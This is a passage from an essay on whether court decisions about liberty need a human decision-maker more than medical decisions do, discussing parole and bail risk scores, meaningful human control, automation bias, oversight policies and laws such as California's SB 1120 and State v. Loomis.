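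Louisiana's ban and Israel's quarantine both attach a fixed consequence to a system's output. The quarantine rule used the facts that mattered, since standing near an infected person is how people catch the virus. But a parole hearing is supposed to establish whether a particular prisoner has changed, and the ban prevented Alexander from showing the board that he had. A legislature can turn almost any discretionary decision into a rule, so having a rule isn't enough to show that nobody needs to consider the individual.

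Much of Alexander's complaint would remain if no machine were involved. A law that barred everyone with two drug convictions from parole would also have denied him a hearing. The tool may make such a law easier to defend, because a risk score looks like a finding about him in particular.

The same tool, TIGER, has also helped people get out of prison. Theortric Givens left Louisiana's Angola prison after 44 years, in part because of a low score, according to Louisiana State University (LSU). His liberty was at stake as much as Alexander's, but he has no reason to complain that a machine helped to free him. If he had later attacked someone, the victim could have complained, but mainly that the score was wrong. As with insurance, the case for requiring a human is much stronger for refusals than for approvals.

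### Condemnation and consent

The state imposes both speeding fines and prison sentences without the offender's consent, but only prison sentences seem to need a judge. One reason is that a speeding fine hardly condemns anyone. Isaac Taylor's *Justice by Algorithm* (2023) develops this idea with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy works out each sentence herself, while Judge Joe always adopts the recommendation of a program that chooses sentences as well as she does. Taylor argues that Joe's sentences do not express condemnation, because Joe has not considered why this offender should get this sentence and isn't morally responsible for its content.

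Joe has presumably followed the trial, though, and may be appalled by what the offender did. The number of months is the only thing he has no view of his own about. Taylor requires that people with the standing to act for the community keep moral responsibility for every sentence. This limits how anyone may design a sentencing program, but Taylor doesn't conclude that courts must avoid algorithms.

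Condemnation also explains why a machine is not always acceptable even when the question is one of ascertainable fact. Whether a man committed a burglary is as much a fact as whether a woman has a tumour, but a program that convicted him would also be condemning him. Still, condemnation can't be the only feature that calls for a human, because nobody condemns Nadia, and the parole board had no need to condemn Alexander again.

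Consent explains why some of the decisions at the other end of the table don't need a human. Two people who let a program settle a dispute over a £400 deposit have given up a hearing, as they were entitled to, and a patient who agrees to an AI reading of her scan has done much the same. But some decisions don't need a human even without consent. Drivers don't agree to speed cameras, and the Israelis who got text messages hadn't agreed to quarantine. Consent also isn't always enough, because an offender who chooses a machine can't give up the public's interest in condemning his crime.

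### Transplants and the harm of a mistake

Organ allocation counts against the natural idea that people need a human involved when a decision could ruin or end their lives. Suppose a transplant service has one liver and forty patients who could receive it. After a public debate, the service has published a formula that gives points for urgency, tissue match and time on the list. A program adds up the points, the liver goes to the woman at the top, and the man in second place dies. A mistake in that ranking would be worse and harder to undo than almost any other, but patients would have good reason to fear a surgeon who could override the ranking to favor someone she knew.

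*On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) suggests that dignity may be a reason for human control over end-of-life decisions and the distribution of medical resources, even where safety isn't in question. For transplants, people can exercise that control when they choose the formula and when they correct a wrong blood test. It's harder to see how the man in second place would gain dignity if a human had added up the points.

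The harm of a mistake matters in a less direct way. A country could, for example, impose 30 days in jail for driving at twice the speed limit and use cameras that never err to catch offenders. If one driver was taking his unconscious daughter to hospital and the law made no exception for emergencies, a human judge could only confirm what the camera recorded. But a law that jails people without exceptions is a bad law, whereas a small fine without exceptions is tolerable. Harsh penalties are a reason to allow excuses, and then somebody has to decide whether an excuse is good enough.

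Reversibility explains even less. The Louisiana board could reconsider Alexander's case next year if the law allowed it, while nobody can take back a transplanted liver. Yet Alexander seems to have a stronger claim to a human decision than a patient who needs a liver. Getting a decision right the first time is especially important when it can't be undone, and that may favour the machine.

Competing values don't always require a human to decide each case either. Tasioulas criticises Kahneman and colleagues for treating bail mainly as a prediction, which leaves out the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on the defendant's dependants. Where such values have no common scale, he sees a reason to let people choose, because choosing expresses and develops their characters. That is persuasive for someone choosing a career, but it is a weak reason to give a judge discretion, since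 the defendant gains nothing from the development of the judge's character. The transplant service had to weigh values that were just as hard to compare, and it did so once, in public, for everyone on the list. That is possible only where people can foresee most of what will matter, as they probably can when allocating livers, but not for all the people in Nadia's position.

### A human who bears the moral weight

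In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues that judges and doctors alike owe people a human decision when fundamental interests such as life and liberty are at stake, even if experts agree that a machine has decided correctly. She does not divide liberty from health, and her examples include both a life sentence and a refusal to cover life-saving treatment.

Her argument starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. Judges and doctors have special duties of this kind because they already have a relationship with the defendant or the patient. When they make a life-changing decision, Susienka thinks, respect requires them to bear its moral weight. They must appreciate what the decision means for this person's life, endorse it as their own judgment,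 and communicate it to them.

In Susienka's view, a machine can't do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share the vulnerability that lets a judge imagine what prison would be like. A doctor who merely passes on a program's output doesn't do it either. The wrong in these cases is that no person has made the decision their own, even though the decision itself may be perfect. This differs from a responsibility gap, where a machine has caused harm and nobody can fairly take the blame.

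She also thinks such a decision fails to treat people as individuals. A program draws on data about other people, so it might judge her by her postcode or by what her parents did, when she deserves a judgment about her own case. This is the least convincing part of the argument because, as Huq pointed out, human judgment relies on generalisations too.

Susienka argues that delegation also harms the decision-makers. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the man in front of her also has to confront whether the law is just. If people stop making such decisions, they may lose the capacity to make them and their sense of responsibility for their society's laws. She concludes that there is a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She wants public debate to settle which ones, and expects them to concern people's liberty, health and relationships.

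A rule that requires a human to decide can't make her feel the weight of the decision. A magistrate sentencing her thirtieth shoplifter of the month may feel almost nothing. Susienka would fairly regard that as the magistrate's failing, but the shoplifter still gets a human decision without the respect that was supposed to come with it.

### A patient who would die of a human error

Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain. Doctors would miss 20 fatal conditions, and a program would miss 12 of those 20 and no others. Eight more people would then die if doctors made the diagnoses than if the program did. One of the eight may have had a doctor who listened to her, took her fear seriously and agonised over whether to send her home. Her family could reasonably say that the hospital would have shown her more respect by using the program.

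Susienka could reply that the doctor should use the program and then take responsibility for acting on the result, as doctors do with blood tests. A doctor who knows the program's record has good grounds for endorsing its diagnosis. But to save all eight patients, she has to accept the result even when her own judgment disagrees. Susienka worries about this kind of deference, in which people suppress their own judgment because they assume the AI knows best.

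She also concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, provided that we are honest about what we give up. Some people may prefer a machine because they have suffered biased treatment, and she would not stop them from having one. So her argument shows that delegation involves a loss, but not that the loss always outweighs everything else. In the chest pain case, eight lives seem clearly more important than that loss. The doctor can still break the news and help the patient decide what to do.

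The same test applies in court. If a judge mistakenly sends a man to prison for three extra years, it is little comfort to him that she found the decision hard. As the break-even example showed, the worse the typical error is, the more a human hearing has to be worth. But sentences have no ground truth, so a court can't count the wrongful years its judges impose the way a hospital can count its eight deaths. This makes Susienka's argument harder to outweigh in sentencing than in diagnosis, but it gives no reason to think that liberty deserves more respect than health. Where a court can measure its errors, as it partly can with bail, the argument has to be weighed against them, just as it does in a hospital.

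### Decisions that nobody should have to carry

Susienka wants someone to bear the weight of a terrible decision, but people may do better to avoid that weight in some cases. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses choices in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 50 and the other 80. Whichever she saves, she fails in her duty to the other.

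People can cope with a painful choice by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by making the choice and living with it, or by handing it to somebody else. Handing it to another person mostly moves the distress to that person. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher thinks delegating to one can be better for everybody. The drawback is a responsibility gap, which he believes we should sometimes welcome.

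Danaher restricts his argument to tragic choices and reliable systems. He also wants open discussion before anyone delegates, because an organisation could use a machine to hide a choice it should answer for. Di Nucci objects that managers who hand a decision to a machine are as responsible for the outcome as if they had decided it themselves. Danaher compares these managers to people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. They are responsible for choosing arbitration, but the purpose of arbitration is to separate that choice from the arbitrator's ruling.

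Danaher's argument is fairly strong when there are too few ventilators. Guilt does not help the patient who dies, and it may make the doctor worse at treating the next one. She can still sit with the family and explain the rule, which would give them part of what Susienka wants. Susienka also says she is not mainly concerned with decisions so urgent that people have no time to take back control.

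The argument is much weaker for a judge who must choose between prison and a community sentence for a mother of small children. That choice may be equally tragic, but a court could hardly tell her that it had used a program to spare the judge's feelings. The court would be choosing to separate her from her children, whereas the patients were already in danger from their illness and the shortage.

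### When the state imposes the loss

The best argument for treating liberty as special rests on that last difference. A tumour can kill a patient without anyone deciding anything, but a prison term exists only because officials impose it. Officials who use force on the public's behalf have to justify it to the person they use it against. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that an AI algorithm's decision cannot count as made in the public's name. If they are right, even a perfectly accurate sentencing program would lack the authority to send anyone to prison.

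More accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, because it concerns who is entitled to decide. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse this kind of legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as fairness and efficiency. They draw on theories of the state's legitimacy, focusing on consent, democratic authorisation and public reason. Public reason is roughly the idea that a government must justify its power with reasons its citizens could accept (MINT Lab's summary of the paper).

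These theories don't obviously exclude machines, since a legislature could openly adopt a sentencing program and publish how it worked. A secret program would be harder to defend, but even secrecy may not be decisive. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) argues that opacity makes government by algorithm illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights. The defence is therefore strongest if it concerns what an official has to do for the person, such as hear and answer his objections, and not merely who gave the official power.

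Even if the defence succeeds, it gives special importance to coercion, and liberty matters only because the state usually takes it by force. Two changes to Nadia's story separate coercion from the loss of liberty. Suppose she feels unsafe at home and asks to spend a week on a locked ward. She gives up as much freedom of movement as if the hospital had forced her to stay, but no judge needs to approve it. Now suppose the hospital has already detained her and wants to inject her with a drug she refuses. The injection is meant to help her health and won't confine her any further, but her claim to have a human hear her objection is at least as strong as it was when the hospital detained her.

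A defender of liberty could say that the injection also violates her liberty, in the wide sense of control over her own body. That sense is reasonable, but it puts liberty at stake in much of medicine, so the contrast between liberty and health no longer separates judges from doctors.

Coercion alone still doesn't determine which decisions need a human. A speeding fine is coercive, but the state can justify it with a photograph, a recorded speed and the text of the law. It could justify most quarantine orders with a record of where someone was and when. Such records couldn't justify Nadia's detention or a four-year sentence, because the law leaves open a judgment about the person, and somebody has to defend that judgment. Coercive decisions seem to need a human mainly when the rules and the facts don't settle the case.

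The defence also leaves out the woman whose insurer won't pay for the treatment that would save her life. A private company makes that decision, no one uses force against her, and her illness is what threatens to kill her. Yet Susienka seems right to group her with the prisoner. Like the patient whose insurer refuses a knee operation, she needs reasons and a way to dispute them, and she can't realistically find another insurer now that she is ill. If a public insurer had refused her, the state would be responsible, but she would need the same things.

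## What makes human control meaningful?

Louisiana could add a human to its parole rule without changing a single result. If a clerk checked that each prisoner's score was moderate or high and then signed the refusal, every refusal would involve a person, but Calvin Alexander would still have no hearing. Requiring a human therefore achieves little unless the rule specifies what that person must do. The clerk would not meet the standard usually called meaningful human control, which requires enough human involvement that the outcome depends on human reasons and someone is responsible for it.

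### From weapons to hospitals and courts

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from arguments about weapons that can choose their own targets. McCoy and colleagues found the phrase in a 2001 article on future warfare. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces it to the later political debate and cites a 2013 paper by the campaign group Article 36. Diplomats at United Nations talks came to agree that people should keep some control over such weapons, although Davidovic notes that they had no agreed definition of it. The vagueness probably helped, since governments could support the phrase while meaning different things by it.

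Researchers later applied the idea to self-driving cars, surgical robots and diagnostic programs, and McCoy and colleagues extended it to sentencing, bail and parole. The problem differs between these fields. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, point out that individual preferences are fundamental in medicine, unlike in the debate about weapons. In court, a human usually makes the decision already, so the worry is more that the judge has stopped deciding than that nobody could stop the machine.

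### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) gave the most influential account. As Hille and colleagues summarise it, a person can be involved in three ways without having meaningful control. She may be present but lack information or options. She may help cause the result without being able to understand what the system is doing. Or she may have some simple control over the system but too little for anyone to hold her morally or legally responsible for what it does.

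Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons. The "system" includes the program and the people and rules around it. The second, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who designed, adopted or uses the system. That person must understand what the system can and can't do, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

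Neither condition requires a human to decide each case. A lift with no operator is under meaningful control if it stops when someone puts a hand in the door and if an engineer who understands it is accountable for its safety. The theory can therefore show that some decisions would fail one of the conditions without a human, but it can't by itself establish a right to a human decision.

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group based mainly at Delft University of Technology, later derived four properties from these conditions that engineers could look for:

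1. People have specified the situations in which the system may act, including the moral limits, and it stays within them. A bail tool tested on adults should not score a fifteen-year-old.
2. The human and the machine work with compatible pictures of the task and of each other. A judge should know whether "high risk" refers to violence or to missing court.
3. The people who bear responsibility have the ability and authority to control the system.
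4. The machine's actions are explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A court could record who chose the cut-off between "medium" and "high", and why.

### Testing a bail score

A bail decision should depend on how likely the defendant is to miss court, how much that would matter, and what jail would do to him and his family. We can test whether a system tracks these reasons by changing one fact at a time. Suppose the defendant missed a court date last year because he was in hospital. The reason for his absence should count in his favour, but a tool that only counts missed dates gives him the same score as a man who stayed at home. Now suppose his young daughter would go into care if he were jailed. This should affect the decision but not the score, which only predicts whether he will miss court.

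The score alone therefore fails the tracking condition. The court as a whole may still meet it, because the judge can hear about the hospital and the daughter and consider them. But judges respond to irrelevant things too, as the New York bail research suggests. If a judge jails a man because she dislikes his manner, her decision doesn't track a good reason, even though a human made it.

Tracing can also fail because it requires one person to both understand the score and recognize that they must answer for the decision. The judge knows that she must answer for it, but she may not understand the score. The tool's designers, who do understand it, may never think of themselves as answerable to a man in jail. A short training course could teach the judge to understand the score if the tool adds up points for a few facts, but not if a company keeps the program's workings secret.

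Louisiana's parole ban raises the harder problem of whose reasons a system should track. The legislators wanted prisoners with moderate scores to lose their hearings, and those prisoners do lose them, so the system tracks the legislators' reasons well. It doesn't track the reasons that a parole board exists to consider. Calvert distinguishes the distal reasons of lawmakers, designers and society from the proximal reasons of the people close to a system's operation. This distinction describes the conflict but doesn't settle which reasons ought to count. Without a separate account of that, a cruel rule could pass the tracking test just because a machine applies it exactly.

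### Testing a scan reader

The reasons that matter in breast screening are easier to state in advance. The program should help find dangerous tumours early without alarming too many healthy women. Its score should rise if a tumour appears in the image, and shouldn't change if the hospital buys a new X-ray machine. A program that had learned to recognise the equipment used for high-risk patients would fail the second requirement, even if it was accurate in the hospital where its designers trained it. The pneumonia program described earlier also failed to track the relevant reasons, because asthma lowered its estimate of danger even though asthma was a reason for more care.

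A trial like the Swedish one is good evidence that scan-reading software tracks the right reasons when hospitals use it as they did in the trial, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

Tracing is satisfied if the radiologist knows what kinds of tumour the program tends to miss, accepts that she is answerable for the reading, and has time to look at the image. It could be satisfied even if no radiologist looked at the low-scoring scans. The head of the screening programme could choose the cut-off, study the evidence for it, monitor the cancers that appear between screenings, and accept responsibility for the result, so that a woman whose tumour the program missed would know whom to ask for an explanation.

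A hospital could therefore automate some scan readings and keep meaningful control of them, if a trial had tested that use. A court could not easily do the same with bail, because no cut-off set in advance can allow for every personal circumstance, such as a hospital stay or a daughter. This resembles Tasioulas's contrast between sentencing and diagnosis, but the difference here depends on how well people can state the relevant reasons beforehand, rather than on whether liberty or health is at stake.

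### Lists of principles

Calvert turns the theory into nine operating principles, based on a comparison of work on weapons, driving and health care. Two are tracking and tracing. Three concern what to examine. People should distinguish distal from proximal control, treat the machine, its users and its regulators as one system, and apply the standard to existing systems as well as new designs. Another three are to involve a wide range of affected people, make clear who does what when humans and machines share control, and build in a backup for failures. The last is continual updating, in which designers and regulators correct the system after evaluating it and users improve with training and experience.

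Updating is especially useful in court. If judges keep setting a score aside because the defendant was in hospital, somebody should notice the pattern and change the tool. Otherwise each defendant depends on having a judge who asks about such circumstances. But the nine principles are a general guide, and each field has to work out the details. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder than tracing to build into a general framework, and the bail score has the most trouble with tracking.

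*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) proposes five requirements for medicine. Doctors must be able to override a program when its advice conflicts with the patient's values, the clinical context or their own assessment. Hospitals must not force doctors to follow the program's advice. Doctors must be able to trace and, as far as possible, explain its output. Patients must know when AI is involved. Doctors must keep the authority to choose which of the available tools to use for a patient.

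The ban on forced automation applies even when a doctor is free to disagree with the software. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe image-reading software that moves on automatically when the radiologist accepts a finding but asks for a justification when she disagrees. Agreeing is quicker, and she has a long list of scans to read. In their view, departing from the program's output should be as easy as accepting it, which a hospital could check by timing both.

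The last requirement is more doubtful. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that a patient's right to informed consent should not limit the doctor's choice of diagnostic tools. This conflicts with the right to refuse AI diagnosis, which Ploug and Holm defend. If the hospital can provide another reading, it is hard to see why the doctor's authority should prevail.

Hille and colleagues reviewed how writers on health care had used the concept of meaningful human control up to September 2021. They found 42 relevant documents, but 28 of these contained only one or two paragraphs on it. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for the control. Only 8 of the 42 documents mentioned tracking and tracing, though the documents that discussed conditions for control agreed that these two were central. Twenty-five passages named clinicians as the people exercising control, and only five named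 patients. Hille and colleagues conclude that there was no robust concept of meaningful human control for health. Because they searched for that exact phrase, they would have missed writers who discussed the same problem in other words.

They also warn that the label "meaningful human control" can seem to justify a system. A hospital might have excellent control of a program it should not use at all. The insurer discussed earlier could fully understand a program that predicts which refusals patients won't challenge, adjust it daily and accept responsibility for it, but that control would be part of what the insurer was doing wrong.

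### What a human adds and costs

McCoy and colleagues weigh the benefits of human control against its costs. Humans adapt better than machines to unusual inputs, including images altered to fool a program in ways a person wouldn't notice. They can also interpret vague rules in light of the circumstances. Because humans and machines tend to make different mistakes, one can catch what the other misses.

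That last benefit depends on whether the human judges independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 women have tumours. The program misses 20 of them, and a radiologist reading alone misses 25. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only about 5 (0.20 × 0.25 × 100), and the pair can find the other 95. But if the radiologist looks carefully only at the scans the program has flagged, the pair misses at least 20, and the hospital pays for two readers but finds no more tumours than the program would flag alone.

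Human control also has drawbacks. Somebody has to build the means of monitoring the machine, and the machine may have to pause while a person decides. Errors can occur when control passes between the two. Human input also makes a system less predictable. McCoy and colleagues imagine automated cars crossing a junction at high speed, each relying on what the others will do. If any driver might take over, every car has to allow for it, and the junction may become less safe even if each driver's choice is sensible. Courts have a milder version of this problem, because less predictable decisions make it harder for lawyers to advise clients.

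Human control can also reintroduce bias. Because no human can interfere, people may choose automated arbitration or escrow, in which a neutral party holds money until both sides have done what they promised. McCoy and colleagues add that such a system may only hide existing biases by appearing objective. Whether the moral reasons for a human judge outweigh the drawbacks therefore depends on the task, and McCoy and colleagues give no method for weighing them.

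### A supervisor with nothing to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine. The person checking may be unable to follow what the machine does, and even a motivated person can't watch a screen for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. If the machine rarely fails, the person comes to trust it. Meanwhile, they lose the skills they would need to take over.

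Improving the program can therefore make the team perform worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose three programs each make 1,000 decisions under a human supervisor.

| Program | Wrong decisions | Caught by the supervisor | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Good | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Excellent | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A supervisor watches a poor program closely because she knows it is poor, but she trusts a good one and so misses most of its mistakes. She trusts an excellent program too, but it makes so few mistakes that missing them hardly matters.

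One cautious rule would avoid the middle row. In high-stakes decisions, people should not hand a task to a program unless it is significantly better at it than a competent human. But many policies also require a human to supervise the program. If the program meets this standard, the supervisor will have very little to correct, and her interventions may do more harm than good. If she can still correct it often, it probably doesn't meet the standard. So someone who adopts the rule for the sake of accuracy has little reason to want a supervisor as well.

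The alternative is to divide the task and leave each part to whoever does it better. A doctor doesn't recount the cells in a blood sample, and nobody thinks she has lost control of the diagnosis. Six design principles fit this approach:

- Division of labour: everyone knows which parts belong to the human and which to the machine.
- Complementarity: each does what it is best at, and the human leaves the machine's part alone.
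- Dynamism: where both can do a part well, they can hand it back and forth, which also keeps the human in practice.
- Co-evolution: users can adapt the tool as their needs change.
- Pragmatism: the tool fits existing working practices, even old-fashioned ones.
- Context-sensitivity: the balance between the other principles depends on the decision.

Complementarity conflicts with the doctor's power to override, which is on Omeljančiuk and colleagues' list. If a program really is better at one part of the task, letting the doctor change its answer will usually make things worse. But this assumes that the parts of the task can be fully separated. At a bail hearing, the program could predict who will miss court and the judge could weigh that risk against other considerations. But if a defendant tells her that he doesn't intend to come back, she must be able to set the prediction aside, even though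 she will sometimes use that power for bad reasons.

The rule is also difficult to apply to sentencing, because nobody can show that a program is significantly better where there is no ground truth. Courts could still use a mediocre tool as advice, since a judge who knows its faults is less likely to rely on it too much. Improving the tool could therefore make it more dangerous, at least until it became much better than the judge, so a court that upgrades its tool should test the judge and the tool together again.

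An organisation may keep supervisors more alert by checking their decisions or by inserting deliberate errors to see whether they notice. Adding a second supervisor tends not to help, because each relies on the other.

### Blame for following the machine

Suppose a radiologist clears a scan with a visible tumour because the program didn't flag it. Automation bias explains her mistake but doesn't settle whether she is to blame. Experts are as prone to it as novices, and training does little to remove it. If the hospital gave her a minute for each scan and a program that is nearly always right, most people in her place would eventually make the same mistake, and the managers who designed her job are more to blame than she is. If she had plenty of time and didn't look, she can't excuse herself by citing a general human weakness.

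A doctor can reasonably rely on a well-tested program, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that refusing without good reason to use a tool that reduces errors would be a professional failure. They distinguish a duty to consult the tool from a duty to defer to it. This distinction helps when the doctor and the program disagree, but less when both make the same mistake. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors uncritically accept an AI's agreement with their own wrong assessment in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions. The power to override the program does not protect against these errors, because the doctor sees no reason to use it.

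In court, automation bias can wrong a person even when the machine is right. When a radiologist defers to a correct reading, the patient still gets an accurate result. But a judge who defers to a score and detains a man who would have fled may reach the right result without considering his argument that he had a job and a home. If Grant, Behrends and Basl are right about duties of consideration, he has a complaint that the patient lacks.

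Harm caused by a machine can also leave a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds. In the first, nobody deserves blame for the harm. In the second, nobody can explain the decision to the person it harmed. In the third, officials cannot account for the decision to the public. In the fourth, the people who build and use the system do not recognise a duty to prevent the harm. These gaps need different remedies, since compensating the person harmed, for example, does not give them an explanation of the decision.

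Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that opaque programs create a gap in responsibility in medicine. Hospital teams have long shared responsibility, but each member can in principle explain what she contributed, and others can question it. If nobody can reconstruct what the program contributed, the doctor has to answer for a result she neither understood nor controlled. This is a serious problem if she had no choice about using the program, but less so if she chose one with a good record for the task, because she can then explain why she relied on it, much as she can for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows.

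The problem is often that responsibility falls on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A rule that makes the judge or doctor responsible can formally close the gap while leaving them with no real control. The third Delft property rules this out by requiring responsibility to match ability and authority.

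### Different purposes need different designs

Davidovic argues that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for, and that its purpose determines where the human should be and what she needs to know. The table gives five purposes that Davidovic distinguishes, with an example of each from bail or breast screening.

| Purpose | What the design needs | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
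| Safety and precision | A human wherever tests show that this reduces mistakes | A radiologist reads only the kinds of scan on which she improves the result |
| Responsibility | A clearly identified person with good grounds for relying on the system | The head of screening answers for the cut-off |
| Dignity | A human who makes the final decision | A judge decides whether to detain the defendant |
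| Democratic engagement and consent | Affected people who understand enough to agree or object | The defendant sees the facts behind his score and disputes them |
| Trust in the institution | Visible human involvement, which may change nothing | A radiologist's name appears on the letter |

A design that serves one purpose may do nothing for another. A law that made the owner of a bail program liable for every mistake would settle who is legally responsible, but still no human would have considered the defendant. Requiring a judge to make the final decision would respect the defendant's dignity, but it could increase errors if she overrode the program badly. Different purposes also require different explanations. A doctor concerned with safety may only need to know when not to trust the program, while a defendant who wants to challenge his score needs to know what went into it.

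The last purpose is the most troubling. Davidovic includes it because people sometimes want human control for the sake of appearance, but doesn't claim this is a good reason. The fairness experiments described earlier suggest that an institution could easily gain trust this way.

A defendant needs an accurate decision, someone who answers for it, and a chance to object. One person at one stage of the process should not be expected to provide all three, because testing the tool before adoption improves accuracy most, while the hearing gives the defendant the best chance to object.

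### When oversight protects the tool

Green doubts that requiring humans to oversee government algorithms protects anyone. Of the 41 policies he surveyed from around the world, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that the human must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. Green objects that judges can already disagree with risk scores and often do so to the defendant's disadvantage. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right.

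Green argues that if people can't oversee an algorithm effectively, requiring them to do so makes matters worse, because it lets a government feel justified in adopting a faulty tool. Northpointe acknowledged that COMPAS could make mistakes and advised staff to override it where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect, claimed that the tool had few if any unintended harmful effects because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. Such assurances make the tool's errors seem tolerable. When an error harms someone, the agency and the seller can blame the worker who failed to catch it.

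This objection is strong against policies that assume a human can fix any defect in a tool, but weaker as a general claim about people. Green cites an evaluation in which Allegheny's workers overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and in Dane County the judge seems to have done at least as well as the tool under some ways of weighing mistakes. Whether oversight works therefore has to be tested for each tool and each group of users. As Green recognises, the objection is also no reason to remove the human and keep the tool.

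He proposes to move the main check from the individual case to the institution. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it even with a human in charge. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start until it had democratic approval.

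This would have forced some useful questions about risk scores before courts bought them. But democratic approval is not a complete safeguard, since elected legislators passed Louisiana's parole ban. Green's first stage would have to stop such a rule, and that depends on someone independent being willing to reject it. Institutional review can show whether a tool works well, but it happens before the tool is used on any particular person. Catherine Taylor would still have needed somebody with time and authority to notice that the background check had confused her with someone else.

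### Machines that can grant but not refuse

An agency with millions of cases can't give everyone a careful human hearing. One solution is one-way delegation, in which a machine may grant a request but only a human may refuse it. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries regardless of who was at fault, set out plans for such a system. The corporation was receiving about two million claims a year and accepting about 96% of them.

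The program first checks that a claim is complete, then tries to classify the accident. A statistical model built on 12 million earlier claims estimates how likely it is that the corporation should accept the claim. If the estimate is high enough, the program accepts it. If not, a second model scores how complex the claim is, and the program accepts the simple ones. The program cannot decline a claim, and staff handle all the rest. Someone with a cut that needs stitches gets an answer quickly, while staff handle the claim of a person with several severe injuries and post-traumatic stress after a car crash.

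This design serves several of the purposes in the table because a human still deals with the people who are refused. As with insurance, they most need reasons and a hearing. At an acceptance rate of 96%, about 80,000 people are refused each year, and staff have more time for them if nobody has to read the other files.

The same approach could work for bail. Suppose a judge has 100 hours for 1,000 defendants, or six minutes each. If a program could immediately release the 500 with the lowest risk scores, she would have twelve minutes for each of the others, and nobody would go to jail without a hearing. But a wrong release can harm a victim, whereas the cost of a wrongly accepted injury claim is shared by many people. The court would need good evidence about the low-scoring defendants and would still have to decide how much risk to accept on the public's behalf.

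The judge would also know that every defendant she sees had not qualified for automatic release. That is some evidence of risk, but the score in the file already includes it, so she may count it twice. A court could guard against this by also sending her some randomly chosen low-scoring defendants without telling her which they are.

One-way delegation can't work if granting one person's request means refusing another's. A program that gives a liver to the first patient on the list also denies it to the second. Granting a request is also not always the safer choice. In Utah, the patient wants her prescription renewed, but the dangerous mistake is to renew a blood thinner for someone with a new ulcer. A program allowed to approve renewals but not refuse them would protect patients from the less serious error. The same problem arises in breast screening, where a woman hopes for a clear result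 but could die if it is wrong. A hospital therefore has to ask which mistake it most needs a person to prevent before it adopts the rule.

Delay is a further problem, because a claim that nobody has refused may still wait for months. People with unusual injuries, incomplete records or poor English will probably wait longest, since their claims are harder for a program to classify. If the agency then cuts its staff because the program handles most of the work, the delay amounts to a refusal that no human has decided on. The rule would have to set a time limit for the human decision and provide funding for enough staff to meet it.

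## What human involvement do laws require in courts and in medicine?

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's software may approve a treatment but may not refuse, delay or change it on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. A Californian who needs a knee operation therefore has a stronger right to a human decision than Calvin Alexander had in Louisiana, where he lost his parole hearing because of a score.

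Under most laws elsewhere, whether a human must be involved depends on factors such as who makes the decision, what data the machine uses or how serious the effects are. These laws, too, fit poorly with the idea that decisions about liberty need a human more than decisions about health do.

### Scores and prescriptions in the United States

The leading American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison by a judge who had seen his COMPAS risk score. He objected that he couldn't check the score because the company that made the tool kept its formula secret, and that the score described groups of people rather than him. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score must not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give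 other reasons that independently support the sentence. The judge must also receive a written warning about the tool, including that its method is secret and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

The ruling requires a human to decide and give reasons, which is close to what Tasioulas wants from a judge. But it also lets judges use the score, as one factor among several, to decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The alternative is often prison, so it is hard to see how the score could influence that decision without also influencing whether the offender is imprisoned. A judge can also rely on the score first and find her independent reasons afterwards. And since the formula stayed secret, she can obey the ruling while relying on a number she can't interpret, which is what Grant, Behrends and Basl object to.

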